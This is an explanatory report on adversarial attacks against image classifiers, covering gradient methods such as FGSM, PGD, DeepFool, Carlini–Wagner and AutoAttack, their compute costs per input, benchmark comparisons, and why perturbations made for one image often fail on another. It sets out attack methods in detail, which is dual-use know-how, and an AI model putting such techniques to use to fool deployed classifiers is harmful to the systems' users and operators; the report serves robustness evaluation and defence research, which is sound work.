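# Why adversarial attacks are computed input by input, and what that cost means for defence

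## Adversarial examples and the claim that each one must be computed afresh

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or forbidden output. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), shows a picture of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner after an attacker adds noise too faint to see. Researchers call this noise a perturbation. The standard ways of finding one run a new calculation for every input, using the model's internals. This takes computing time and access to those internals, and both requirements might matter to someone defending a model.

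Attacks of this kind are older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces them to work from 1988, and traces attacks on the simple linear models in spam filters to 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently developed the method that nearly everyone now uses, which searches for the perturbation with gradients. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example".

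### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

A classifier uses numbers called weights to assign an input one label from a fixed list. Engineers define a loss, a single number that is small when the model gives the right label a high probability and large when it does not. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed examples. In an attack, as Mądry and colleagues describe it, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

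The gradient of the loss with respect to the input guides that adjustment. For an image, the gradient has one number per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

In this example, an image has four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds the results. It labels the image A if the sum is zero or more, and B if the sum is negative. The image below has a sum of 0.3, so the classifier correctly labels it A, with a probability of 57% under the standard logistic formula. The attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.05.

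| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Gradient of the loss | Attacker's change | New brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2 | −0.85 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −3 | +1.28 | +0.05 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1 | −0.43 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −2 | +0.85 | +0.05 | 0.55 |

The attacker brightens each pixel where the gradient is positive and darkens each pixel where it is negative. This lowers the sum by 0.4, to −0.1, and changes the label to B. Of the sixteen ways to move four pixels up or down by 0.05, only this one changes the label, so random noise of the same size would usually leave the label unchanged.

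The more pixels an image has, the less an attacker needs to change each one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if every change pushes a linear model's sum in the same direction, the sum moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the change per pixel, m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. In the four-pixel example, that is 0.05 × 2 × 4 = 0.4. An image of a handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test collection, has 784 pixels. With weights of the same average size, a change of about 0.00026 per pixel would move the sum just as far, which is roughly a fifteenth of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

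Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a real linear model, which distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign, the error rate rose to 99%. People read the altered digits without trouble, even though 0.25 is a quarter of the full range, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank.

### The formal definition

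Write k(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an input x. A perturbation δ turns x into an adversarial example if

k(x + δ) ≠ k(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The second condition is the norm bound. A norm measures the size of a perturbation, and papers mostly use one of two. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a bound on it gives every pixel the same small allowance. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, so a bound on it lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot if the rest stay the same. The perturbation in the table has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.05 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.1. In a targeted attack, the first condition is stricter because k(x + δ) must equal one label that the attacker has chosen.

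The bound is a substitute for a condition that is harder to write down, that a person would still see the same thing. It works tolerably well for photographs. In their best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, with an ε that matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Other kinds of input need other limits. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (conference paper 2013, posted online 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Content is hard to remove from such a file, so an attacker mostly has to add to it. For spam, they suggest capping the number of words the sender may change, because too many changes would make the message lose its point.

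Any δ that meets the definition's two conditions counts, even if the attacker guessed it or copied it from somewhere else. The definition does not require the attacker to compute δ, whether from a gradient or in any other way.

### Forward and backward passes, white box and black box

Unlike the four-pixel classifier, a neural network has many layers, each of which multiplies its input by its own weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Computing the gradient takes two passes through these layers. The forward pass runs the input from the first layer to the last and produces the label and the loss. The backward pass starts from the loss and uses the derivatives at each layer to compute those at the layer before. Training uses these derivatives to adjust the weights, whereas an attacker continues the calculation back to the pixels. A gradient step consists of one forward pass,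 one backward pass and a small change to the input.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, counted the operations used in training and found that a backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. For every layer but the first, the backward pass requires two multiplications, each about as large as the one in the forward pass. One computes the derivatives for the layer's weights, and the other passes derivatives to the layer below. A gradient step is therefore usually counted as three forward passes. An attacker doesn't need the weight derivatives, so software that skips them should bring the figure closer to two.

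Attacks are classified by what the attacker has access to, because running a backward pass requires the model's weights. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute the model's gradients, while a black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. NIST's definition of white-box attacks also includes knowledge of the training data, which is not needed to compute the gradient. NIST also recognises gray-box cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but lacks the weights. It says white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions but defends studying them as a test against the worst case, and it calls black-box attacks the most practical.

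### The claim and its three parts

The plainest statement that every adversarial example takes fresh work comes from a paper about an exception. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016; published at a conference in 2017) reported that a single fixed perturbation could fool a network on most images. Its introduction contrasts this with earlier attacks, which required "solving a data-dependent optimization problem from scratch" for each new data point, using full knowledge of the model. That passage describes the methods then in use. The paper does not prove that adversarial examples must be made this way, and its main result is evidence against it.

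Later papers have nonetheless continued to use this description. In their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) called the older approach "per-instance generation" and repeated that each image requires a separate optimisation. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns network intrusion detection systems, adds that making a unique perturbation for each sample can take a lot of computation at scale.

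That 2016 sentence combines a claim about geometry (the perturbation is specific to one input), a claim about compute (finding it takes a new optimisation) and a claim about access (the optimisation needs the whole model).

**Geometry.** Whether a perturbation suits only one input depends on the shape of the model. In the four-pixel classifier it does not: the gradient always points along the same list of weights, whatever the image, so the perturbation in the table flips every A image whose sum is below 0.4. Add a layer and this changes. Biggio and colleagues give the gradient for a network with one hidden layer. If g is the output, h₁, h₂ and so on are the values of the hidden units, w are the weights leading out of those units and v the weights leading in, then the derivative for pixel i is

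g(1 − g) × Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ.

The weights in this expression are constants, but g and every hₖ depend on the input. A new image activates a different set of hidden units and changes their weighting in the sum, so the gradient can point in a different direction. How much the direction changes between images has to be measured. In 2014, two years before the claim appeared in its present wording, Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks were close enough to linear for a perturbation's direction to matter more than the input's position in space, and they concluded that perturbations generalise across clean examples.

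Perturbations can also be more or less specific to an input. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) compares perturbations made for a single tissue image, for all images of one tissue type, such as fat, and for any image. The single-image attack requires an exact digital copy of the image beforehand, which even an attacker with all of the model's weights may not have.

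The effort of computing an adversarial example from scratch varies widely. The fast method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one gradient step, while other attacks take many. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026), which studies attacks that make a detector miss every pedestrian in a picture, defines this effort as C(x, A; f), a function of the input x, the attack algorithm A and the model f. Effort can be measured in iterations, time or queries to the model. Because it depends on the algorithm, the paper defines an input's difficulty as the expected effort over a family of attacks.

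This second part of the claim can fail while the first holds. An attacker can train a second network, a generator, that takes an input and returns a perturbation made for it in one forward pass, with no optimisation during the attack. The reverse is harder to arrange, because an attacker with a perturbation that works on every input has nothing left to optimise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested an intermediate case in one experiment, where they kept the direction of the perturbation the same for all images but searched for the smallest strength that would fool the network on each image.

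The third part, **access**, is the one writers most often confuse with the others. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied receivers that recognise wireless devices by tiny flaws in their signals. They state that the two standard gradient attacks need full knowledge of the victim's parameters and architecture to make a unique perturbation for each sample, and they use a universal perturbation when the attacker lacks that knowledge. This perturbation caused 81.7% of packets to be misclassified when the attacker knew almost nothing about the victim. But they computed it on a surrogate model, which the attacker trains to stand in for the real target. The surrogate removed the need for the victim's weights, and an attacker can also use one to compute a separate perturbation for every input.

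Biggio and colleagues had described that procedure in 2013. Alongside an attacker with "perfect knowledge" they considered one with "limited knowledge", who knows the type of classifier and the features it uses but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate on it (with labels from the real system, if the attacker can query it) and runs the same gradient descent on the surrogate. The attacker still has to compute a new perturbation for each input, but no longer needs the target's weights.

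Szegedy's group had already found another form of the same loophole. Goodfellow and colleagues recount the group's finding that a single adversarial example often fools several networks, even ones with different architectures or training data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cited this result three sentences after their claim about full knowledge of the model, to distinguish it from their own.

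## How an attack on one input is computed, and how much compute it takes

An attacker computes an attack on a single input by taking one or more gradient steps, whether they have the target's own weights or a surrogate's. The standard attacks differ in how many steps they take and what they search for.

### The worst error within ε, or the smallest change that works

Some attacks fix ε in advance and look for the perturbation within it that raises the loss most. With y as the correct label, they solve

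maximise L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Others look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label at all:

minimise ‖δ‖, with k(x + δ) ≠ k(x).

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls these fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, where the budget is the permitted size of the change, not the amount of compute. In the four-pixel example, the best fixed-budget perturbation with ε at 0.05 lowered the image's sum from 0.3 to −0.1. A minimum-norm attack would need to change each pixel by just over 0.0375, because the absolute values of the four weights add up to 8, and 0.0375 × 8 = 0.3.

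A minimum-norm attack is harder to compute than one with a fixed limit ε on the perturbation. Its condition that the label must change has no gradient to follow, because a label either changes or doesn't. The attacker therefore has to replace the condition with a smoother function. An attacker with a fixed limit has little reason to do this, but researchers often do because the result gives them the distance needed to change each input's label, rather than only whether the label can be changed at one value of ε.

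### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The cheapest standard attack is the one that the four-pixel table worked through. Goodfellow and colleagues named it the fast gradient sign method, usually shortened to FGSM:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The rule comes from treating the loss as a straight line near x. If g is the gradient, a perturbation δ raises the loss by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, with one term per pixel. No δᵢ may exceed ε in size, so each term is largest when its pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of gᵢ's sign. The result is the most damaging perturbation allowed for logistic regression, the kind of model in the four-pixel example, but for a neural network, how close it comes to that depends on how accurate the straight-line approximation is.

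The fast gradient sign method takes a single gradient step, which needs about as much compute as three forward passes. With ε at 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make one MNIST network mislabel 89.4% of its test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ε of 0.1 raised another network's error rate to 87%.

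Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found that on some datasets the one-step method could not fool a network on every image, however large they made ε. The method computes a direction once, at the original image, and keeps to it even where the gradient of the loss points elsewhere.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this with the rule

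xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the input to the permitted region whenever a step has left it. Under an ℓ∞ bound the projection is trivial. If a pixel started at 0.80 and ε is 0.05, any value below 0.75 goes back to 0.75 and any value above 0.85 goes back to 0.85. The attack usually begins from a random point inside the region instead of from the original image, so the attacker can run it several times and keep the best result.

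*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test. Its attack on MNIST used 40 steps of size 0.01, with ε set to 0.3. Forty steps take about as much compute as 120 forward passes per image. Attacking 50,000 images therefore takes the equivalent of about 6 million forward passes, while classifying them takes 50,000.

An ordinary network rarely needs so much. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the usual way fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a single FGSM step. The longer attacks matter against a network that someone has hardened by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples computed against it along the way. Their hardened MNIST network gave these results, with costs worked out at three forward passes per step:

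| Attack | Gradient steps | Cost per image, in forward passes | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 3 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 120 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 300 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 800 | 2,400 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 6,000 | 89.3% |

Restarts multiply the compute an attack takes, and here they add few successes. Increasing the forward passes from 120 to 6,000 fooled the network on another 3.9% of images.

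Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the loss levelled off after a few steps, at nearly the same value every time. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the region would be, so the runs were reaching many different local maxima with similar loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if breaking it would take more computation than any realistic attacker has, although their conjecture limits the kind of information an attacker uses rather than the amount of computation.

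### DeepFool: repeated linearisation

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the classifier as linear, jumps to where the label of that linear classifier would change, and repeats from there if the real label has not changed yet. For a classifier with two labels and an output f whose sign decides between them, each jump is

r = −f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂² × ∇f(x).

On the four-pixel image, f is 0.3 and the squared length of the weights is 4 + 9 + 1 + 4 = 18. The pixels therefore change by −0.033, +0.05, −0.017 and +0.033, with the largest change where the weight is largest in magnitude. The ℓ2 norm of this perturbation is 0.071, compared with 0.1 for the FGSM perturbation. The perturbation puts the image exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens it by 2% to cross the boundary.

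With more than two labels, DeepFool computes a gradient for each label, estimates the distance to each label's boundary, and moves the input to the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it usually needed fewer than three rounds. With ten labels, a round takes one forward pass and ten backward passes, which is about as much compute as 21 forward passes, so three rounds take about as much as 63. With a thousand labels, each round would take about a hundred times as much compute. On GoogLeNet, which has a thousand labels, DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image and FGSM took 80. A thousand backward passes would take longer than 800 milliseconds, so the code presumably computed gradients for only the few most likely labels.

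DeepFool takes longer than FGSM, but it found perturbations about a fifth as large on average. The oldest gradient attack on neural networks, from Christian Szegedy's group, solves a series of optimisation problems for each image. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took more than 50 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool, and its perturbations were slightly larger. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, but they believed the perturbations it found were close to the smallest possible.

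### The Carlini–Wagner attack: searching for a constant

The Carlini–Wagner attack, which dates from 2016 and carries its inventors' names, is also a minimum-norm attack. It replaces the yes-or-no condition with a penalty. For a target label t, it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × h(x + δ), where h = max(0, highest score of any other label − score of t).

The scores are logits, the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The penalty h is positive while any other label scores higher than t, and zero once t has the highest score. To keep every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white), the attack optimises a new variable w for each pixel and sets the pixel to ½(tanh w + 1).

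The constant c is hard to choose because the right value differs from image to image. If c is too small, the objective is lowest when the image is left unchanged, and the attack fails. If it is too large, reaching t gets too much weight, and the optimiser changes the image more than necessary. The attack therefore solves the whole problem for one value of c, raises c if it failed or lowers it if it succeeded, and solves the problem again.

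A thorough run tries 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps for each, which comes to 200,000 steps, or 600,000 forward passes, for one image. Few users need that many, since a tenth of the steps usually gives nearly the same result. But Cinà and colleagues found that most implementations default to 10,000 steps per value. Even at such settings, the attack took no more than a few minutes per image when it was new.

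### AutoAttack: several attacks in a row

PGD can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with how strong the model is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced such failures to its fixed step size and to its usual loss, the cross-entropy. If p is the vector of probabilities and z the vector of logits, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

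(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇zᵢ.

When the model is almost certain of the right label, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so the whole expression is close to 0. A defender can cause this by multiplying all the logits by 1,000, which doesn't change any predicted label. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were exactly zero at almost every pixel. Dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

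Their replacement for the cross-entropy loss is the gap between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Rescaling the logits therefore doesn't change the loss. They also replaced the fixed step size with one that starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls, for instance when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. They named the result Auto-PGD, or APGD.

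The new loss made more difference than extra steps usually do. Across 43 hardened models, APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss and to 48.5% with the new loss, using the same number of steps.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. APGD with the cross-entropy loss runs once for 100 steps, which takes about as much compute as 300 forward passes. APGD with the new loss runs 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels, which adds another 2,700. A minimum-norm attack called FAB also targets each of the nine labels and takes at least as much compute. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, tries up to 5,000 modified images at one forward pass each. An input on which all four attacks fail therefore takes about 10,700 forward passes. Evaluators normally drop an input as soon as one attack succeeds, so most inputs to an undefended model take far fewer. *Adversarial Frontiers*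 (2026), which tests ensembles of minimum-norm attacks at set budgets of 4,000 to 12,000 queries, lists AutoAttack's compute as variable.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences. Nearly all had lower accuracy under attack than their designers had reported, and for 13 of them the gap was more than ten percentage points.

### The bill for each attack

The table sets the five algorithms side by side, in order of cost.

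| Attack | Setting | Forward passes per image | For 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Classify once | 1 | 50,000 |
| FGSM | 1 step | 3 | 150,000 |
| DeepFool | 3 rounds, 10 labels | About 63 | About 3 million |
| PGD | 40 steps | 120 | 6 million |
| PGD | 100 steps, 20 starts | 6,000 | 300 million |
| AutoAttack | All four parts | About 10,700 | About 535 million |
| Carlini–Wagner | 10,000 steps, 20 constants | 600,000 | 30 billion |

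Papers differ in how they count compute. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) puts the compute for 20 to 100 PGD steps at 40 to 200 times that of classifying the image. This treats a backward pass as taking the same compute as a forward pass. Counted that way, the figures for most of the gradient attacks in the table would be a third lower.

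Researchers still routinely use these attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests a defence with FGSM, PGD at 20 and at 100 steps, a 30-step version of Carlini–Wagner, and AutoAttack. Such tests take a lot of compute because researchers have to attack a whole test set, not just one image. For lack of compute, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs AutoAttack on only a quarter of its test images, without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100. Some of AutoAttack's computation may also be unnecessary. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), an attack called BETA ran 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on average, and AutoAttack did not estimate the models' robustness any better.

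### AttackBench: the same allowance for every attack

Every new attack comes with its own choice of models, steps and restarts, so published comparisons tend to favour whichever attack had more compute. To correct for this, Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, with at most 2,000 passes per image.

Their software wraps the model and counts each forward or backward pass as one query. An attack that uses one of each per step can therefore run for 1,000 steps on the allowance of 2,000 queries, which takes as much compute as 3,000 forward passes by this report's count. When the allowance runs out, the wrapper returns gradients of zero, which stops the search without crashing the attack's code. It also keeps the best adversarial example found, because some implementations return their last attempt even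 when an earlier one was better.

To compare the two families, AttackBench turns fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm ones. It tries one value of ε, doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success, and then narrows the search toward the smallest value that works. If the search takes ten rounds, each round has only about 200 passes.

The score depends on a curve that shows what share of images the model still labels correctly at each ε. A better attack fools images at smaller ε, so its curve falls sooner and has less area beneath it. For each image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that any of the 102 implementations had found, and drew the curve of an imaginary best attack from these. An attack's optimality is then

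(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the point at which the best attack has fooled every image, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the best attack's curve. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known result on every image. It does not guarantee that no smaller perturbation exists, since the yardstick consists of attacks too.

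These are some of the results for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm:

| Attack | Implementation | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | Original | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |
| PGD without a random start | Foolbox | 94.6% | 999 | 989 |
| APGD | ART | 77.5% | 1,037 | 504 |
| FGSM | Several | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |
| Carlini–Wagner | ART, AdvLib | 62.5% | 1,321 | 640 |
| DeepFool | Foolbox | 46.8% | 129 | 128 |

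The version of APGD that targets several wrong labels scored slightly higher, at 97.6%, and also ranked first on ImageNet under this norm. Under the ℓ2 norm, DDN ranked first on both datasets. Nearly all the leading attacks use only the gradient's direction, and all the first-place attacks vary their step size.

The older minimum-norm attacks did poorly. DeepFool's perturbations were much larger than the smallest available, contrary to what its designers believed in 2015. Carlini–Wagner used nearly all of its 2,000 passes and did no better than FGSM did with 60, partly because its search was designed for many thousands of steps. Its score therefore doesn't show how well it could do with more passes.

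Two implementations of the same attack can also differ more than two different attacks do. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, the original APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the version in the ART library scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of starting APGD from five random points instead of one. ART therefore used up its passes at large values of ε and never reached the small ones. On ImageNet, under the ℓ∞ norm, the original scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library, which defaults to the newer loss, scored 97%. Some versions of Carlini–Wagner and FAB run two backward passes when one would be enough. A model may therefore appear robust to APGD only because it was tested with a poor implementation.

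### Repeated work within one attack

Successive steps of PGD run the same network on almost the same image, so much of the arithmetic repeats. Hou and colleagues measured how much each layer's values changed from one step to the next in ResNet-18, a common image network. In the last layer of a normally trained model, the change fell from 38.5% at the first comparison to about 8% three steps later. In a hardened model, it fell from 6.5% to 0.6%.

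Their attack, Spiking-PGD, reuses a layer's previous output unless the values coming in have changed by more than a threshold. Reuse alone would stop the gradient from getting back to the image, so the attack takes the gradient at the stored output and passes it back through the layer's weights. With the same compute, Spiking-PGD fooled models more often than PGD and two related attacks did on three image datasets, and the gap was widest when compute was most limited. In the version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Hou and colleagues add that AutoAttack did worse than all the others at equal compute, which is to be expected because it divides its compute among four attacks.

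It is less clear how much compute this saves in practice. Hou and colleagues measure compute as the share of full operations that the attack carries out, and the reuse applies to the forward pass. The backward pass, which is about two thirds of the compute in a gradient step, still has to go through every layer. An attack that skipped 70% of the forward computation and none of the backward would therefore save only about 23% overall. The gradients also don't settle as the layer values do. In Hou and colleagues' measurements, the gradient at the last layer of the ordinary model changed by more than 60% at every step, although they describe the gradients as converging quickly.

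They also used the method to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, and report savings of up to 70% with no loss in final performance. Their detailed results for accuracy under attack support a saving of about 55%. Full training gave a model that kept 48.75% accuracy under attack. The run that matched this with the least computation used 45% as much as full training and kept 48.78%. Accuracy fell to 45.37% with 32% of the computation, and to 43.66% with 28%.

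### Why some inputs cost far more than others

All these estimates assume that the attack runs for its full length. An attacker can stop as soon as the label changes, and the number of steps this takes depends mainly on the input's distance from the nearest boundary. In the four-pixel classifier, a PGD step of 0.01 lowers the sum by 0.08. With ε at 0.05 and a limit of 40 steps, an image with a sum of 0.03 changes label after one step, which takes about 3 forward passes. The original image, with a sum of 0.3, needs four steps, or about 12 forward passes. An image with a sum of 0.5 never changes label, because the bound allows a total drop of only 0.4, so the attack runs for all 40 steps and uses 120 forward passes. The average for the three images is 45 forward passes, and the failed attack accounts for most of it.

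The same thing happens on real test sets. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* justifies cutting the attack to 40 steps on the grounds that it usually succeeds early on vulnerable images, and that extra steps on resistant images hardly raise the success rate.

Results that Mądry and colleagues report for a hardened CIFAR-10 network allow a rough estimate of the spread. The network labelled 87.3% of images correctly without an attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Suppose an attacker tries the cheapest attack on every correctly labelled image, moves on to the next attack only for those that survive, and finds that each attack fools every image the weaker ones would have fooled. For every 100 images in the test set, the costs are then:

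| Attack | Images attacked | Forward passes for each | Images newly fooled | Forward passes per newly fooled image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.3 | 3 | 31.2 | About 8 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 56.1 | 21 | 6.1 | About 190 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 50.0 | 60 | 4.2 | About 710 |

The last row uses about two thirds of the compute and accounts for a tenth of the successes. The average over all three rows is about 107 forward passes per fooled image, but hardly any of the images take close to that many.

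The usual measures of robustness also hide this spread. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at a single input as the distance to the nearest change of label. They divide this distance by the size of the image, then average the results over the dataset. Two models with the same average can have very different numbers of images close to a boundary. An attacker who will accept any 30 of the 100 CIFAR-10 images can stop after FGSM, which takes about 260 forward passes in total, but an attacker who needs a particular image may find that it is one of the 46 on which all three attacks fail.

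## Why a perturbation made for one input often fails on another

An attacker could avoid most of this compute by reusing a perturbation that worked on another input. Whether this succeeds depends on the decision boundary, the set of points where a classifier is tied between two labels. If the boundary faces the same way near both inputs, one perturbation may move both across it, but if it faces different ways, a perturbation that moves one input across may only move the other along the boundary or away from it.

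### Linear classifiers

A two-label linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, has the same gradient w at every input, so the smallest perturbation in the ℓ2 norm that changes the label always lies along w. An attacker who finds this perturbation for one input can use the same direction for every other input with that label, and only has to make the perturbation long enough.

Inputs with the other label need a perturbation in the opposite direction. In the four-pixel classifier, the perturbation that lowers an A image's sum from 0.3 to −0.1 also lowers a B image's sum from −0.2 to −0.6, moving the B image further from the boundary. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) therefore distinguishes a universal direction, which the attacker may add or subtract, from a universal vector, which the attacker can only add. A two-label linear classifier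 has a universal direction that fools it on every input, but a single vector fools it on only half of them if the two classes are equally common.

Even a linear classifier has boundaries facing several directions when it has more than two labels. Each label i has its own weights wᵢ, and the boundary between labels i and j is perpendicular to wᵢ − wⱼ. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) gives the best perturbation under an ℓ∞ bound as ε × sign(w_t − w_l), where l is the input's present label and t is the label whose boundary is nearest. Two images of dogs may therefore need different perturbations if one is nearest to "wolf" and the other to "fox". Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that one perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class. However, the directions perpendicular to the boundaries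 of a linear classifier with 1,000 labels span at most 999 of the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

### A ReLU network with two inputs

Most image networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With one hidden layer, the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the active units (those with positive input), where wⱼ are the weights into unit j and vⱼ is the weight out of it. The gradient therefore changes only when the set of active units changes.

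A classifier with two inputs is enough to show the effect:

f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) − 1,

with the positive label wherever f is above zero. A single ReLU unit can compute the maximum, because max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Take the points A = (1.5, 0) and B = (0, 1.5), which both have f = 0.5. At A the unit is active and the gradient is (1, 0). At B it is inactive and the gradient is (0, 1).

| Perturbation | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm | f at A | f at B |
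|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−0.5, 0), made for A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, −0.5), made for B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (−0.5, −0.5), shared | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A value of zero puts the point on the boundary, and a slightly longer perturbation takes it across. A's perturbation doesn't change the value at B, because lowering x₁ has no effect where x₂ is larger. Making it longer doesn't help either, since even (−5, 0) leaves B's value at 0.5.

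The shared perturbation works on both points, but its ℓ2 norm is larger than that of a perturbation made for one point. Under an ℓ2 bound of 0.6, an attacker can change either label with a perturbation made for that point, but no single perturbation changes both. Under an ℓ∞ bound, the shared perturbation needs no larger bound, because A's perturbation changes only x₁ and B's changes only x₂. The gap in ℓ2 norm widens with more coordinates. If f is the maximum of n coordinates minus 1, and each of n points has 1.5 in a coordinate of its own and 0 elsewhere, the shared perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5√n. For 100 points, that is ten times the norm of a perturbation for one point, while the ℓ∞ norm stays at 0.5.

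For some pairs of inputs, no single perturbation can change both labels, whatever its size or the norm used to measure it. Suppose a classifier labels x by the sign of f(x) = |x₁| − 1. A point with x₁ = 1.5 changes label only if x₁ falls by between 0.5 and 2.5, and a point with x₁ = −1.5 changes label only if x₁ rises by that much, so the same perturbation cannot change both.

### How much the boundaries of real networks have in common

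In the paper that introduced universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether a perturbation made for one image would also fool CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, on others. They computed perturbations for a randomly chosen image with DeepFool and with FGSM, rescaled them to various lengths and added them to the other images. At an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, these perturbations fooled the network on far fewer images than a perturbation optimised to work across many images, which fooled it on 85%.

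A perturbation aimed at a single image can have a much smaller norm than that. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, measured an average DeepFool perturbation of about 64 on AlexNet, a network of nearly the same design. By this rough comparison, a perturbation shared across images is about thirty times as long under the ℓ2 norm. It is still hard to see, because an average image has a norm of about 50,000.

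Random noise needs a norm of about 20,000 to change most labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that if the decision boundaries near different images were oriented in unrelated directions, the best shared perturbation would need about the same norm. Its norm is ten times smaller, so the orientations must be related.

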